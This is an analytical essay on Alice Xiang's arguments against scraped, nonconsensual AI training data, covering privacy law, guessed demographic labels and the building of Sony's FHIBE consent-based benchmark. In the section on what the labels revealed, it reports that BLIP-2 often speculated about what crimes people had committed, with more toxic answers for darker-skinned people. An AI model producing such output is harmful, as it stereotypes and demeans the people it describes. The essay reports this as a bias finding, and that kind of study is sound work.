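# Alice Xiang's case against web-scraped and nonconsensual AI training data

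## Who Alice Xiang is and how AI came to rely on scraped data

Alice Xiang is a lawyer and statistician who heads AI governance at Sony and leads a research group at Sony AI, its AI research division. Xiang argues that AI developers should stop building systems on web-scraped data. Web scraping is the automated copying of images, text or sound from websites, usually without asking the people who made them or appear in them. Today's chatbots and image generators learned largely from scraped material. Xiang argues that scraping invades people's privacy, makes AI less fair and takes creators' work without payment, and that developers could collect data with consent instead.

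Xiang's argument involves both training data, which a model learns from, and evaluation data, which is used only to test a trained model. Her team has built a consent-based image dataset for testing, but training takes far more data than testing.

### From data science to Sony

Xiang studied economics and statistics at Harvard and development economics at Oxford, then worked as a data scientist at a technology company. In Sony AI's *Sights on AI* (2024), a question-and-answer profile, Xiang recalls becoming interested in AI ethics in 2014 while working on a first commercial machine-learning model. The model's data had known biases and left some people out, and Xiang had no guidelines for assessing how that would affect the model. Xiang then went to law school at Yale and later joined the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, academics and civil society groups.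 Sony AI's *Launching our AI Ethics Research Flagship* (2021) gives Xiang's title there as Head of Fairness, Transparency, and Accountability Research. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), Xiang recalls becoming concerned about data sourcing in that job, because developers who wanted to check their models for bias kept having to use improperly collected datasets.

Xiang started Sony AI's ethics research lab in 2020 and later took on AI ethics for the whole Sony group. Sony AI's profile page, *Alice Xiang*, lists Xiang's current posts as Global Head of AI Governance, with the rank of vice president, and Lead Research Scientist. The governance office sets AI policy for Sony's businesses and reviews their projects for compliance, while the lab publishes research. Xiang therefore writes about data collection while also having to make rules for product teams, at a company that sells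 music, films and games and has a commercial interest in how others use them.

Xiang's main public statements since 2023 range fairly widely, and some have little to do with scraping:

- 2023: *Being 'Seen' vs. 'Mis-Seen'*, a law review article on the tension between privacy and fairness in computer vision, the branch of AI that works with images. A podcast interview, TWIML AI's *Privacy vs Fairness in Computer Vision with Alice Xiang*, covers similar ground.
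- 2023: Andrews, Zhao and colleagues' *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation*, a conference paper with Xiang as a co-author, on how to collect images of people for testing AI.
- April 2024: Xiang's *Rihanna’s ‘Fenty effect’ could teach AI developers about inclusivity and fighting bias*, an op-ed in Fortune about skin-tone bias.
- December 2024: the Sony AI profile, about Xiang's career and the state of AI ethics.
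- November 2025: Xiang, Andrews and colleagues' *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, a paper in Nature that introduces FHIBE, the team's consent-based image dataset. The AIhub interview, a month later, is about the same project.
- March 2026: MIT Learn's *An Industry Benchmark for Data Fairness*, an episode of the podcast Me, Myself, and AI, on corporate AI governance, FHIBE and consent.
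- May 2026: Xiang's *Are We Entering the Age of Data Nihilism?*, an op-ed in TIME about people's loss of control over the data that AI companies use.
- Mid-2026: AI Magazine's *The AI Interview*, on why Xiang thinks data deserves more scrutiny than AI outputs.

### How developers make a scraped dataset

Nobody in the pictures takes part in building a scraped dataset. A program called a crawler visits web pages, follows the links on them and saves what it finds. The dataset's builders extract the addresses of images and any nearby text, such as captions. They filter out broken, tiny or irrelevant files. A person or a program gives each image a label for a model to connect it with. Then the builders release the collection for others to download.

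ImageNet did more than any other dataset to make this normal. A team led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li presented it in 2009. The team took a long list of nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, ran them through image search engines and downloaded the results, so the search companies had already done the crawling. Because search results contain a lot of junk, the team paid online workers to confirm that each image showed what the noun named, such as a teapot or a beagle. It did not pay the photographers or the people in the photographs. ImageNet grew to more than 14 million images.

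In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet, trained on about 1.2 million of those images, won ImageNet's annual recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Much of the field soon switched to deep learning, the method behind AlexNet, and Xiang and colleagues credit ImageNet with enabling that shift.

Human checkers are slow, which limits the size of a dataset that relies on them. LAION-5B, released in 2022 by the German non-profit LAION, used none. Its builders searched the code of web pages in Common Crawl, a public archive, for images with "alt text", the short descriptions that site owners write mainly for blind visitors, and used those descriptions as labels. An AI model called CLIP then scored how well each picture matched its text, and the builders threw out the pairs that scored too low. Of roughly 50 billion candidates, 5.85 billion remained.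 LAION published the web addresses and text but not the pictures, so everyone who trains on the set has to download their own copy of each image from the original site.

The image generator Stable Diffusion used data from LAION-5B, according to an article in Lawfare. The article says that the developers of such systems didn't ask for permission, although search engines have long crawled the web in the same way. The copying is comparable, but unlike search engines, image generators mostly don't send people to the pages the pictures came from.

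Scraping spread partly because research ethics rules hardly restricted it. Universities require ethics review for studies on human subjects, but the rules class data that is already public as "minimal risk". Andrews and colleagues point out that a project can therefore gather millions of photographs of people without review by an ethics board. Xiang tells AI Magazine that many organisations also keep scraping, despite lawsuits and regulators' attention, because it is "inexpensive and familiar". In *Are We Entering the Age of Data Nihilism?*, she writes that the race to build AI became in large part a race for data once OpenAI had shown that more data and more computing power produced much better models.

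Xiang and colleagues looked at 27 datasets of images of people that researchers have used to test computer vision systems for bias, and most of them came from the web or from other scraped datasets. This isn't a sample of all AI data, but one might expect fairness researchers to be more careful than average about where their images come from. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), a case study of newer datasets that pair images with text, reports inconsistent consent and a lack of data governance.

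### Three claims on one photograph

A data rights holder is anyone with a claim over a piece of data, whether they appear in it, created it, or own its copyright. Scraping can override three claims. The person in a photograph has a privacy claim over their face and body, the photographer or whoever bought the rights has a copyright claim over the picture, and either may want payment. Payment is usually less a right in itself than something people can ask for once a developer needs their permission, which is one reason they tend to go unpaid when developers don't seek it.

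Settling some of these claims can leave others unresolved. Suppose a photographer in Chicago takes a picture of a woman at a street market and posts it online under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and reuse it if they credit the photographer. A company copies it into a training dataset and gives the credit. That settles the copyright claim, and the photographer gave up any fee by choosing a free licence. But the woman agreed to nothing, and she may not know that the picture exists. The photographer didn't own the woman's privacy and so couldn't give it away, and the current Creative Commons licences don't license privacy or publicity rights.

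Dataset builders have often missed this or chosen to ignore it. *Large image datasets* (2020) criticised the "creative commons loophole" as an excuse for avoiding informed consent, and urged computer scientists to treat consent as rigorously as anthropologists and medical researchers do. Andrews and colleagues make the same objection and add a legal argument based mainly on two laws.

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, requires anyone who processes personal data to have one of six legal grounds. One is consent, which people can withdraw at any time. Another is the organisation's "legitimate interests", unless the person's own interests and rights outweigh them. The GDPR also bans the processing of biometric data used to identify someone unless an exception applies, such as when the person has explicitly consented or has clearly made the data public.

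Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), or BIPA, applies to private organisations that collect biometric data such as fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of face geometry. Before collecting any of these, the organisation must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and must get a written release. People can sue over violations, for at least $1,000 if the organisation was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose.

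Andrews and colleagues overstate what the GDPR demands. They write that it treats images containing faces as biometric data and requires consent for processing them. Under the regulation's recital 51, though, a photograph counts as biometric data only when it is processed by technical means that can identify a particular person. If the market had been in Lyon, a developer who used the picture to teach a model what a fruit stall looks like would need a legal ground, but it might not have to be consent. The picture would count as biometric data if the developer ran face recognition on the woman to identify her.

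BIPA similarly excludes photographs from its definition of a biometric identifier but includes scans of face geometry. In *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), a US federal appeals court let Illinois users go ahead with a class action over face templates that Facebook had made from uploaded photographs. So the law protects the woman at the market less than the paper implies, and how much depends on what the developer does with her picture. The objection to the loophole still holds, because a licence from the photographer is neither a GDPR ground for using the woman's data nor a written release from her.

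### Why Xiang thinks the problem can't be fixed later

Xiang's central thesis is that some problems with AI have to be addressed early in development. Developers can reduce some kinds of bias late in the process, for instance by adjusting a model after testing it, but for consent and compensation, Xiang tells AIhub, "there's no patching you can do on the tail end". In IEEE Spectrum's *Why Rip Off Creatives if Generative AI Can Play Fair?*, Xiang draws on the work at Sony to explain that when developers review an AI system only at the end, many of the problems they find are very hard to address because they began with the data.

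Part of the difficulty with consent is that it must come before the data is used. Informed consent is agreement that someone gives freely after hearing how the data will be used and what the risks are. A developer who contacts a person after training a model can only ask whether they object to something that has already happened. Similarly, a person who withdraws consent under the GDPR can stop later processing that depended on it, but the earlier processing stays lawful.

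The people in scraped photographs are also hard to find. A scraped photograph comes with a web address and perhaps a caption, but rarely with the person's name or contact details. FFHQ, a dataset of faces scraped from the photo-sharing site Flickr, lets people opt out. Andrews and colleagues call this option "hollow" because people never opted in and so may not know they are in the dataset.

If someone does find out and complains, the builders can delete the picture from their own copy or take down the whole dataset, as the creators of seven of the 27 datasets that Xiang and colleagues compared did. By then other people will have downloaded it, and withdrawn datasets continue to circulate inside newer ones. Deleting the picture also doesn't change models that have already learned from it. The sure way to remove its influence is to retrain the model without it, and no company is likely to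 do that with a large model for one photograph.

The thesis is weaker for payment, because a court or a settlement can make a company pay years after the copying took place. That works fairly well for a novelist whose name is on the book, but badly for the woman at the market. The company would have to know who she is to pay her, and the easiest time to find out was before it took the picture.

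## Scraped photographs of people: the privacy and fairness arguments

Xiang argues that scraping photographs of people damages fairness as well as privacy, partly because it leaves researchers to guess the labels they need to test models for bias. Human-centric computer vision models detect, recognise or describe people in images. To find out whether one works worse for some groups than for others, a developer compares its error rates across groups on a fairness benchmark, an evaluation dataset with group labels for the people in it. A scraped photograph rarely comes with the person's name, and almost never with their age, ancestry or gender.

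### Guessed labels

For FairFace, a dataset of faces from Flickr, paid online workers guessed the race, gender and age of the person in each picture. When at least two workers agreed, the builders treated their answer as the truth. When none agreed, they threw the picture out. Xiang (2022) objects in *Being "Seen" Versus "Mis-Seen"* that throwing out these pictures can remove multiracial, transgender and non-binary people, who may not fit the categories neatly.

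Xiang and colleagues warn that when workers guess the traits of people in photos, their guesses can entrench stereotypes, hurt the people they mislabel and undermine any test that relies on the labels. If workers label a long-haired man as a woman because of his hair, a model that judges gender by hair will make the same mistake. The test will then count the model's answer as correct and miss the bias.

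People are also fairly bad at this kind of guessing. Andrews and colleagues report that in MIAP, a dataset of people in everyday scenes, annotators couldn't put 40.2% of the people into an age group. Make-up and facial expression sway estimates of age, and annotators are less accurate about people outside their own demographic group. They recommend asking the people in the pictures instead.

A test can still be useful when its labels are guessed. *Gender Shades*, the 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru that drew wide attention to bias in face analysis, used photographs of members of parliament and labels that other people had assigned. It found that commercial gender classifiers did worse on women and on people with darker skin. An observer can judge skin tone from a photograph reasonably well, but gender and ancestry are harder to judge, so self-reported labels matter most for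 those.

### The catch-22

In the AIhub interview, Xiang describes developers' reliance on improperly collected data to check for bias as a "catch-22", because they were using unethical data to try to make AI more ethical. In her law review article, she gives the example of Proctorio, whose software monitors students during online exams. A student researcher tested the software's face detection on FairFace, a dataset whose subjects had never agreed to take part, and found that it worked less well on Black faces.

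In 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a dataset meant to reduce bias in face recognition. The first reactions were favourable, but then journalists reported that the pictures came from Flickr. Plaintiffs sued IBM under Illinois's biometric privacy law. They also sued Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which, according to Xiang, had used the dataset to make their own models fairer. A company that had made no attempt to reduce bias in its models would not have faced these suits.

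Xiang and colleagues list five options for a practitioner who wants to check a model:

1. Use a diverse public dataset with detailed annotations, and accept the legal or ethical risk.
2. Use one of the few public datasets collected with consent, and add the missing annotations.
3. Use a private dataset that outsiders can't inspect.
4. Use a dataset that its creators have quietly withdrawn but that still circulates inside other datasets.
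5. Don't check for bias.

The 27 datasets that the team compared offered a poor choice. Most were scraped, and creators had withdrawn seven of the 27, usually without saying why. Creators mention consent for only four, and they give few details. Those behind the Chicago Face Database and Meta's video dataset, Casual Conversations v2, don't explain how they obtained consent. The creators of Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of households around the world, do explain this, but they don't list AI development as a purpose of the collection.

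Xiang's team had an incentive to find gaps because it was presenting its own dataset as the way to fill them. But a separate survey that Andrews and colleagues cite supports the same conclusion. It covered 28 computer vision datasets used in fairness research between 2014 and 2021 and found that the creators had designed only eight with fairness in mind. Seven of those eight showed people, and all seven came from the web.

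The catch-22 was worse for some tasks than others. Casual Conversations v2 has 5,567 people, but they mostly sit indoors facing the camera, with only their head and shoulders in view. A developer could use it to check a face detector for video calls, but it's of little use for checking whether a car will detect a pedestrian. It also has no pixel-level annotations, which mark exactly where a face or an arm is in the image. The scraped datasets with those annotations had limited demographic information, none of it self-reported.

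### Being "seen" and being "mis-seen"

In Xiang's terms, a person is "seen" when developers collect and process pictures of them to build a computer vision system, and "mis-seen" when a finished system fails on them, for instance by not detecting them or by mistaking them for someone else. Most people would like to avoid both. But models often perform badly on a group because their training data included few pictures of it, and the obvious fix is to collect more, often from people with good reason to distrust the technology.

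Staying out of the data doesn't protect people of colour from face recognition. In 2019 US police arrested Nijeer Parks, a Black man, because of a faulty face recognition match. He spent ten days in jail and paid close to $5,000 for his defence before the case was dismissed for lack of evidence. Xiang points out that police have used these systems on people of colour despite their lower accuracy for those groups.

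Xiang doesn't think a minority has to accept more surveillance to get more accurate AI. Including its members in the training data makes a system more accurate for them, but surveillance depends on where someone deploys the system and on its reference set, the collection of known faces that it compares new faces with. A training set of anonymous strangers mostly can't serve as a reference set the way a police file of mugshots and names can, because matching a suspect to an unknown face from Flickr identifies nobody.

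I think that's broadly right, but it weakens part of the privacy case against scraping.

If inclusion in a training set brings little risk of surveillance, people in scraped photographs mainly lose control over how their pictures are used, since the pictures help build a technology they may oppose. People can reasonably object to that, but it's a smaller harm than being tracked.

Training data can also aid surveillance. Reverse image search can put names to anonymous faces, as Xiang acknowledges. Some data is dangerous because of what a model can learn from it. Andrews and colleagues describe a study that trained a model to tell Uyghur, Korean and Tibetan faces apart. The participants had given informed consent, which protects the people who give it much better than it protects the rest of their group. Critics feared that such a model could help the Chinese authorities monitor Uyghurs, including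 those who had never taken part.

### Xiang's remedies

The law review article discusses five kinds of remedy. Xiang least favors exceptions to privacy law, such as letting developers train and test on public images without consent while keeping strict rules for deployment. This would make diverse data easier to get, but the people in the pictures would lose their say over its use. A narrower exception would let companies collect demographic details solely to audit their systems. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains one for high-risk systems. Such an exception helps developers get demographic labels, but they still need the photographs.

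Another idea is to involve the affected communities in designing the system. This could work for something local, such as a security system for a school. It's much harder for a general face detector, because the affected community is more or less everyone and people have little reason to contribute.

Xiang finds trusted third parties more promising, and TWIML AI lists them among the solutions she suggested in the 2023 interview. An independent body could collect images for many developers and spread the fixed costs, such as drafting a consent form that satisfies every country's law, which costs the same for a thousand pictures as for a million. That body would have to be trustworthy, and a public one isn't automatically a safe choice. The US standards agency NIST has tested face recognition on mugshots, visa photographs and images of exploited children. Microsoft tried a platform for buying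 pictures from volunteers, called Trove, and closed it in 2021 after collecting just over 60,000.

Technical fixes offer limited help. Developers can't train face recognition on blurred faces, and software that finds the faces to blur may itself process biometric data without consent. Xiang had two objections to using synthetic people instead. The first was that they looked unconvincing, which was true in 2022 but which image generators have since largely overcome. The second still holds, because the generators learned from photographs of real people, which raises the same consent problem.

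Finally, Xiang proposes a legal right against being mis-seen. She imagines someone whose phone, train gate, café and office all fail to recognise them on the same day. That person couldn't sue over any of these failures, since US discrimination law mainly covers areas such as jobs, housing and finance. Under the proposed right, people could sue, or regulators could audit, when a system worked much worse for one group, even if nobody had intended it. Companies would have a strong reason to test for bias, but they would also need more data about minorities, and Xiang concedes that the right wouldn't solve the consent problem. The right would work best alongside a third party that could supply the data.

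### How to collect the pictures instead

Andrews and colleagues draw on the criticism of scraping to advise people who build evaluation datasets. They recommend writing down the dataset's purpose and permitted uses before collecting anything, and ideally having other researchers review that statement. This makes it harder to invent a justification afterwards or to start using the data in ways the participants never agreed to. They also advise against repurposing datasets that weren't built for fairness testing, because these usually lack the necessary labels.

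The paper recommends getting plain-language consent from every identifiable person and making it easy to withdraw. For children, a guardian should consent and the child should agree too. Builders should remove bystanders entirely, including their clothes, because software can sometimes recognise people whose faces are blurred. Withdrawal involves an awkward trade-off, which Xiang had noted a year earlier, because builders can delete someone's pictures on request only if they keep enough information to know which pictures are theirs.

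On diversity, participants should describe themselves and be able to choose several categories or write their own answer. The paper suggests asking for exact age, pronouns and ancestry rather than gender and race. Questions about disability and pregnancy should be optional, with only the totals published. Builders should also record the camera and lighting, since dim pictures may partly explain why a model seems to fail on dark skin.

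The authors admit that all this may not scale to training data. They cite GeoDE, a set of about 62,000 photographs of objects, which cost $1.08 per image even without any personal information to protect. At that price, a billion images would cost more than $1 billion. They respond partly by questioning the need for so much data, and they suggest moving research money away from methods that need large datasets. That's a view about what research should value, and it doesn't show that developers could train today's large models on data collected this way.

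### Would requiring consent leave more people out?

In her Fortune op-ed, Xiang argues for better representation without mentioning scraping or consent. She criticises the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-step scale of skin tones that dermatologists first designed to classify how white people tan and burn. Developers who use it check for bias between light and dark skin but miss differences in hue. Xiang reports that her team found models to be less accurate for people with darker or yellower skin, and that major datasets under-represent both groups. A developer can measure hue in a photograph whether or not the person agreed to be in it, so better representation is a separate goal from consent, and the two can conflict.

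Xiang's own work contains much of the argument against requiring consent. Researchers turned to Flickr partly because its pictures were more varied than the ones they already had. Paid volunteers tend to send in staged pictures, and consent forms follow national law, so a dataset often covers only one country. The first version of Casual Conversations, for example, came entirely from North America. Andrews and colleagues add that some African Americans distrust research because of how researchers treated them in the past, and that some women face stigma for being photographed. If these people decline, a dataset built on consent will contain fewer of them.

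Xiang's best reply is that datasets made without consent have poor coverage too. An estimated 1.7% to 3% of the images in three well-known ones, COCO, FACET and MIAP, come from Africa, compared with 44.7% in FHIBE, her team's consent-based dataset. A crawler collects photos of people who are already online, while a team that recruits participants can look for people from groups it is missing. FHIBE also has gaps. It includes no children, participants had to pass a short English test, and the vendors found older people hard to recruit.

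Xiang and colleagues also argue that fairness doesn't always require more pictures of the group for which a model performs poorly. Face verification checks whether two pictures show the same person, and they traced one performance gap between men and women to women's more varied hairstyles. A developer could make the model less sensitive to changes in hairstyle instead of collecting more pictures of women's faces.

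These replies are much stronger for testing than for training. FHIBE has about 4,600 images from Africa, which is enough to reveal many kinds of failure. A scraped dataset of a billion images would have 30 million from Africa if 3% came from there. Apple says it used more than a billion images to train Face ID, the system that unlocks its phones. A company with a popular photo service could ask its users for permission on that scale, but most others would have to buy images, and Xiang had received quotes of up to $40 each. In a Daedalus essay, Xiang (2024) grants that scraping "leveled the playing field to some extent". A strict consent rule could return the advantage to the few companies that already hold huge collections of people's photographs.

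## FHIBE: what it took to build an image dataset with consent

FHIBE, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people across 81 countries and areas. Most participants sent in about six photographs of themselves. They could use old ones, so the collection runs from 2011 to 2024.

Participants also supplied most of the labels. They gave their age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, and for each picture they described details such as their pose, the weather and the lighting. Paid annotators did the work that required precision, outlining regions such as a left arm or a shoe, in 28 categories, and marking up to 33 keypoints (body landmarks such as the nose or the right knee).

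### Recruitment and consent

Sony hired data vendors, companies that pay members of the public for online tasks, to find the participants. It vetted ten vendors, gave six a trial and chose four, according to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025). Three vendors supplied the images. Before collection began in April 2023, an outside ethics board approved the study, a step that scraping projects can usually skip.

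Vendors had to tell people the pay range before they signed up. They also had to explain that the pictures and personal details would be public and that someone might misuse them, for instance to make deepfakes. Every participant who appeared in a picture signed a consent form that Sony's team wrote to comply with the GDPR. A separate copyright agreement covered each image, so FHIBE doesn't treat the photographer's permission as the subject's. Vendors couldn't reward people for recruiting friends or help them through the sign-up, because the team worried that participants would feel rushed through the consent form.

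Sony excluded residents of mainland China, of countries under US sanctions, and of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington. The datasheet gives no reason for excluding the four states, but Illinois, Texas and Washington have biometric privacy laws, and California has a broad consumer privacy law. If legal risk was the reason, Sony considered collecting faces in Illinois too risky even with signed consent, although it did collect them in the European Union.

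Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their pay. Sony aims to handle each request within 30 days. It deletes the person's pictures, replaces them with similar ones where possible, and emails everyone who has downloaded FHIBE telling them to delete the old version. To handle these requests, Sony has to keep participants' names and email addresses, which it stores apart from the images.

This is an improvement on scraped datasets, whose builders often can't contact the people in the pictures or the people who hold copies. But anyone with a valid email address can register, accept the terms and download FHIBE straight away. Sony doesn't track what they do with it, so it has to trust them to delete the old copy. Participants also agreed that withdrawing wouldn't affect software or publications that others had already derived from their data.

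### Pay

Vendors had to pay at least the local minimum wage for the time they expected each task to take. Xiang and colleagues report that the median payment to people in the pictures was 12 times the applicable minimum. The sums were still modest because the tasks were short. Sony paid the vendors an average of $10.75 per image, or about $65 for six images, before the vendor took any share.

Lower-middle-income economies, a World Bank category that includes India and Kenya, supplied 71.5% of the images, and high-income economies supplied only 11.5%. In COCO, an estimated 89.1% of images come from high-income economies, so testing on FHIBE can reveal failures that COCO would miss. But most of the people who accepted the risks of a public dataset therefore live where $65 buys more than it would in a high-income country. Research ethicists worry about "undue inducement", a payment so large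 that people agree to risks they would otherwise refuse. Xiang's team had good reasons to pay well, and the amounts probably weren't large enough to be coercive, but high pay doesn't by itself make consent freer.

### Bystanders and harmful images

About 10% of the images contained something Sony had to remove, such as a passer-by, a licence plate or a credit card. The team removed these completely instead of blurring them, in line with its own earlier advice. Annotators marked the area, an image generator filled it with a plausible background, and staff checked the results by hand. The team also ran models on four tasks, using the images before and after the change, and found no significant difference in performance.

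The generator was a version of Stable Diffusion, which was trained on scraped images from LAION-5B. So Xiang's team relied indirectly on scraped data to protect the privacy of people in a dataset meant as an alternative to scraping. This doesn't undermine the participants' consent, but it suggests how hard it was to avoid scraped data altogether, even for a team with this much money and motivation.

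Staff also checked every image for violence, nudity and other harmful content. Software compared each file's digital fingerprint with a database of known child abuse images. Researchers have found such images in scraped datasets, where nobody had looked at most of the pictures before release.

### Where the other images went

Sony's vendors delivered 28,703 images, and Sony released 36% of them.

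| Reason for removal | Images removed | Images left |
|---|---:|---:|
| Poor quality or wrong specification | 6,868 | 21,835 |
| Faulty consent or copyright forms | 5,855 | 15,980 |
| Small labelling errors, offensive content and other reasons | about 40 | about 15,940 |
| Suspicion that the sender wasn't the person shown | 3,848 | about 12,090 |
| No itemised reason | about 1,770 | 10,318 |

The paper doesn't account for the last 1,770 or so. Sony probably cut some of them to balance demographic groups. Hutiri and Hoag explain that it randomly dropped images from groups that had more than it needed. The team also threw out pictures with prominent logos, but it's unclear where those fall in the count. A later fraud audit removed another 14 people, who could have submitted at most 140 images in total.

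The images lost to faulty consent and copyright forms may be the most telling. Professional vendors got the paperwork wrong for a fifth of the images, even though they had detailed instructions and a client who was checking. A company that asked its suppliers for consented data and took their word for it would presumably end up with many pictures whose consent it couldn't prove.

### Why good pay may have attracted fraud

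Some people apparently sent in pictures of strangers. Sony removed 3,848 images of 1,718 people on suspicion of this, which left 2,017 people. An automated search for copies online found only 321 of the removed images. The search had a false-positive rate of 62%, partly because it matched similar scenery and famous landmarks. Reviewers found most of the suspicious images by looking for inconsistencies, such as a landmark that didn't fit the place the sender had named.

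Xiang and colleagues suspect that their own ethical choices encouraged this fraud. Because vendors had to pay at least the local minimum wage, someone in a poor country could earn more by claiming to live in a rich one and submitting pictures from there. Vendors also offered more for people who were hard to recruit, such as older people. The images that Sony removed were more likely to show people who were older, had lighter skin or had European, American or Oceanian ancestry. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the senders' motives are unknown. Letting people submit old photographs also made the fraud easier. A vendor who photographs participants in person knows who they are, but gets less natural and less varied pictures.

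After these removals, the team picked 400 of the remaining 2,017 people at random and searched for their pictures by hand. It found pictures of 14 people online (3.5%, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points) and removed those people from the dataset. It didn't search as thoroughly for the other 1,617. If the same rate holds for them, about 55 people in the released dataset (plausibly from roughly 30 to 85) have pictures online.

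Some of these people may have legitimately sent Sony pictures of their own that they had already posted online. But a search can't find pictures behind a login, so the true number could be higher. According to its datasheet, FHIBE may contain a few photographs that somebody took from the web without permission. That is still a tiny share compared with a scraped dataset, and anyone who finds their picture in FHIBE can have it removed.

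### What the labels revealed

The detailed labels are useful mainly because they help developers work out why a model fails. Xiang's team used FHIBE to test person detection models, which find people in pictures, and the models were more accurate for people with darker skin. On FACET, a Meta dataset in which annotators judged skin tone by eye, the models were more accurate for people with lighter skin. A developer's conclusion about which group the models detected better would therefore have depended on which dataset they used.

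The team looked for other differences between the pictures that might explain the conflict. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, did worse when part of the body was hidden and fewer keypoints were visible. Among pictures with many visible keypoints, its performance showed no statistically significant difference by skin tone. This suggests that a developer should first work on detecting partly hidden bodies, though a skin-tone gap could remain, since gaps are harder to detect in a smaller set of pictures.

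Outside research supports this. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota (2025) altered objects and backgrounds in four common benchmarks and found that even small changes affected the models' predictions, which distorted the measured gender bias.

FHIBE also helped explain why RetinaFace, a face detector, did worse on people who use "he/him" pronouns. An important factor was a lack of visible hair, which in this group often meant baldness and made the face harder to detect, while among people who use "she/her" it usually meant close-fitting headwear that left the outline of the face clear. In another test, models that label the parts of a face did worse on older people, largely because the models handled grey and white beards badly. The team reports that earlier research hadn't documented this age gap.

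Combining age group, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone divides FHIBE into 1,234 groups, but the median group has only nine images. The team compared only combined groups with at least ten people.

The team also tested two foundation models, CLIP and BLIP-2. CLIP more often linked people of African or Asian ancestry with rural settings. The team asked BLIP-2, which answers questions about images, what crime a person had committed. It should have declined to guess, but it often answered, and its answers were toxic more often for people with darker skin. OpenAI released CLIP in 2021 and Salesforce released BLIP-2 in 2023, so current models may behave differently.

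In Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE*, Xiang says of such findings, "Without a benchmark like FHIBE, you simply wouldn't know these problems exist." This is a bit overstated, since the paper presents some of its results as confirming known biases. FHIBE's clearer advantage is that it can trace a known gap to something a developer can fix, such as poor performance on bald heads.

### Less varied than the web

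People who take pictures for a paid project tend to stand in the middle of the frame, close to the camera. To measure how much variety this costs, Xiang's team used the Vendi score. A vision model turns each of the *n* images into a list of numbers, and a program calculates how similar every pair is. The results fill a table, *K*, with *n* rows and *n* columns. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of *K*/*n*, the score is:

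exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The score ranges from 1, if all the images are identical, to *n*, if they have nothing in common. One can read it as the number of completely different images that would be equally varied.

FHIBE scores 69.61, compared with 28.65 and 41.92 for the two versions of Casual Conversations, whose subjects also consented. Datasets made without the subjects' consent score higher: 86.17 for COCO, 93.53 for FACET and 151.22 for MIAP. FHIBE closes much of the gap between Casual Conversations and COCO, but MIAP's score is more than twice FHIBE's.

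The team then scored the backgrounds with the people hidden, and the people with the backgrounds hidden. The people in FHIBE are slightly more varied than those in FACET, scoring 28.70 against 27.48. Its backgrounds are much less varied, scoring 31.18 against 53.60 to 74.35 for the three other datasets. Future projects might therefore gain more variety by asking participants for pictures in unusual places than by recruiting more participants.

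The lack of variety also makes FHIBE an easier test. Models did better on it than on scraped datasets on many tasks, and the team thinks the simpler compositions are probably part of the reason. A pedestrian detector that does well on FHIBE could still fail on someone half-hidden behind a parked van.

### Who can use FHIBE, and who does

Users may download FHIBE for free, including for commercial work, but only to find or reduce bias. The terms forbid using it to evaluate tools for law enforcement, emotion recognition and certain high-risk applications in areas such as education, work and immigration. Sony presumably doesn't want its participants' faces to help build such systems. But bias can do a lot of harm in these areas. Police use of face recognition led to Nijeer Parks's arrest, for example, and someone checking a police system for the same flaw couldn't use FHIBE.

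Most of the published evidence about FHIBE comes from Sony. One early outside use is *Fingerprint² Bench* (2025), a hackathon project that tested five small vision-language models on 3,000 FHIBE images. Its makers asked the models to guess details such as a person's job or neighbourhood, then used software to score how positive the answers were. In 14 of 25 combinations of model and question, the answers were least positive for Africa. The average gap between regions was about seven times as large for the worst model as for the best. This is weak evidence, because the makers are anonymous and their write-up is inconsistent about whether they used five or six questions. Still, it shows outsiders can run FHIBE on newer models without Sony's help.

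Other researchers have kept using older data. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) takes its pictures from an existing face dataset. An annotator judged each face's sex and ethnicity by eye, and any image the annotator was unsure about was dropped. Xiang had criticised FairFace for a similar practice four years earlier. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tests newer models on IJB-C, which Xiang and colleagues excluded from their own comparison because it had been discontinued.

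These projects may have begun before FHIBE came out, and FHIBE wouldn't suit every test. It shows at most two participants per picture, so it can't replace a dataset of crowds. It also has no video, while IJB-C has 3,531 people and more than 117,000 video frames.

### From a test set to a training set

Sony paid its vendors about $308,500. Quality checks, legal work and the platform that hosts the data cost about $450,000 more. The total comes to roughly $74 per released image. That figure excludes the salaries of the 25 researchers, engineers and project managers who worked on FHIBE, at least part-time, over two to three years. Those salaries may well have cost more than everything else.

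Xiang and colleagues don't calculate what a training set would cost at these prices, so the totals here are rough estimates. According to *IndicFairFace* (2026), CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. That many images would cost $4.3 billion at the $10.75 Sony paid per delivered image, or $432 million at GeoDE's $1.08 per object image. A dataset the size of LAION-5B, with 5.85 billion images, would cost about $63 billion at Sony's price or $6.3 billion at GeoDE's.

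A real training set could be much cheaper than this. Training images need far fewer labels than FHIBE's do, many of them don't show people, and a company buying millions of pictures could negotiate a lower price. But the estimates could also be too low. Sony rejected most of what it bought, so its payments to vendors come to about $30 per released image. It also bought mostly from countries with low wages, and paying twelve times the minimum wage would cost far more in Germany. A few of the largest AI companies could afford $432 million for data, but a university lab couldn't.

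Recruiting enough people might be harder than paying them. FHIBE accepted at most ten images from each participant. Under that rule, 400 million pictures of people would require 40 million participants, and 5.85 billion would require 585 million. A training project could accept more pictures from each person but would lose some variety.

FHIBE can't show how well a model trained only on images collected with consent would work, because its terms bar training except for tools that detect or reduce bias. A model trained on the test images would get a misleadingly high score, and a generative model might reproduce participants' faces. Xiang's team trained no models from scratch. It tested existing ones, including ArcFace, a face verification model trained on MS-Celeb-1M, a scraped collection of celebrity photographs that Microsoft withdrew in 2019.

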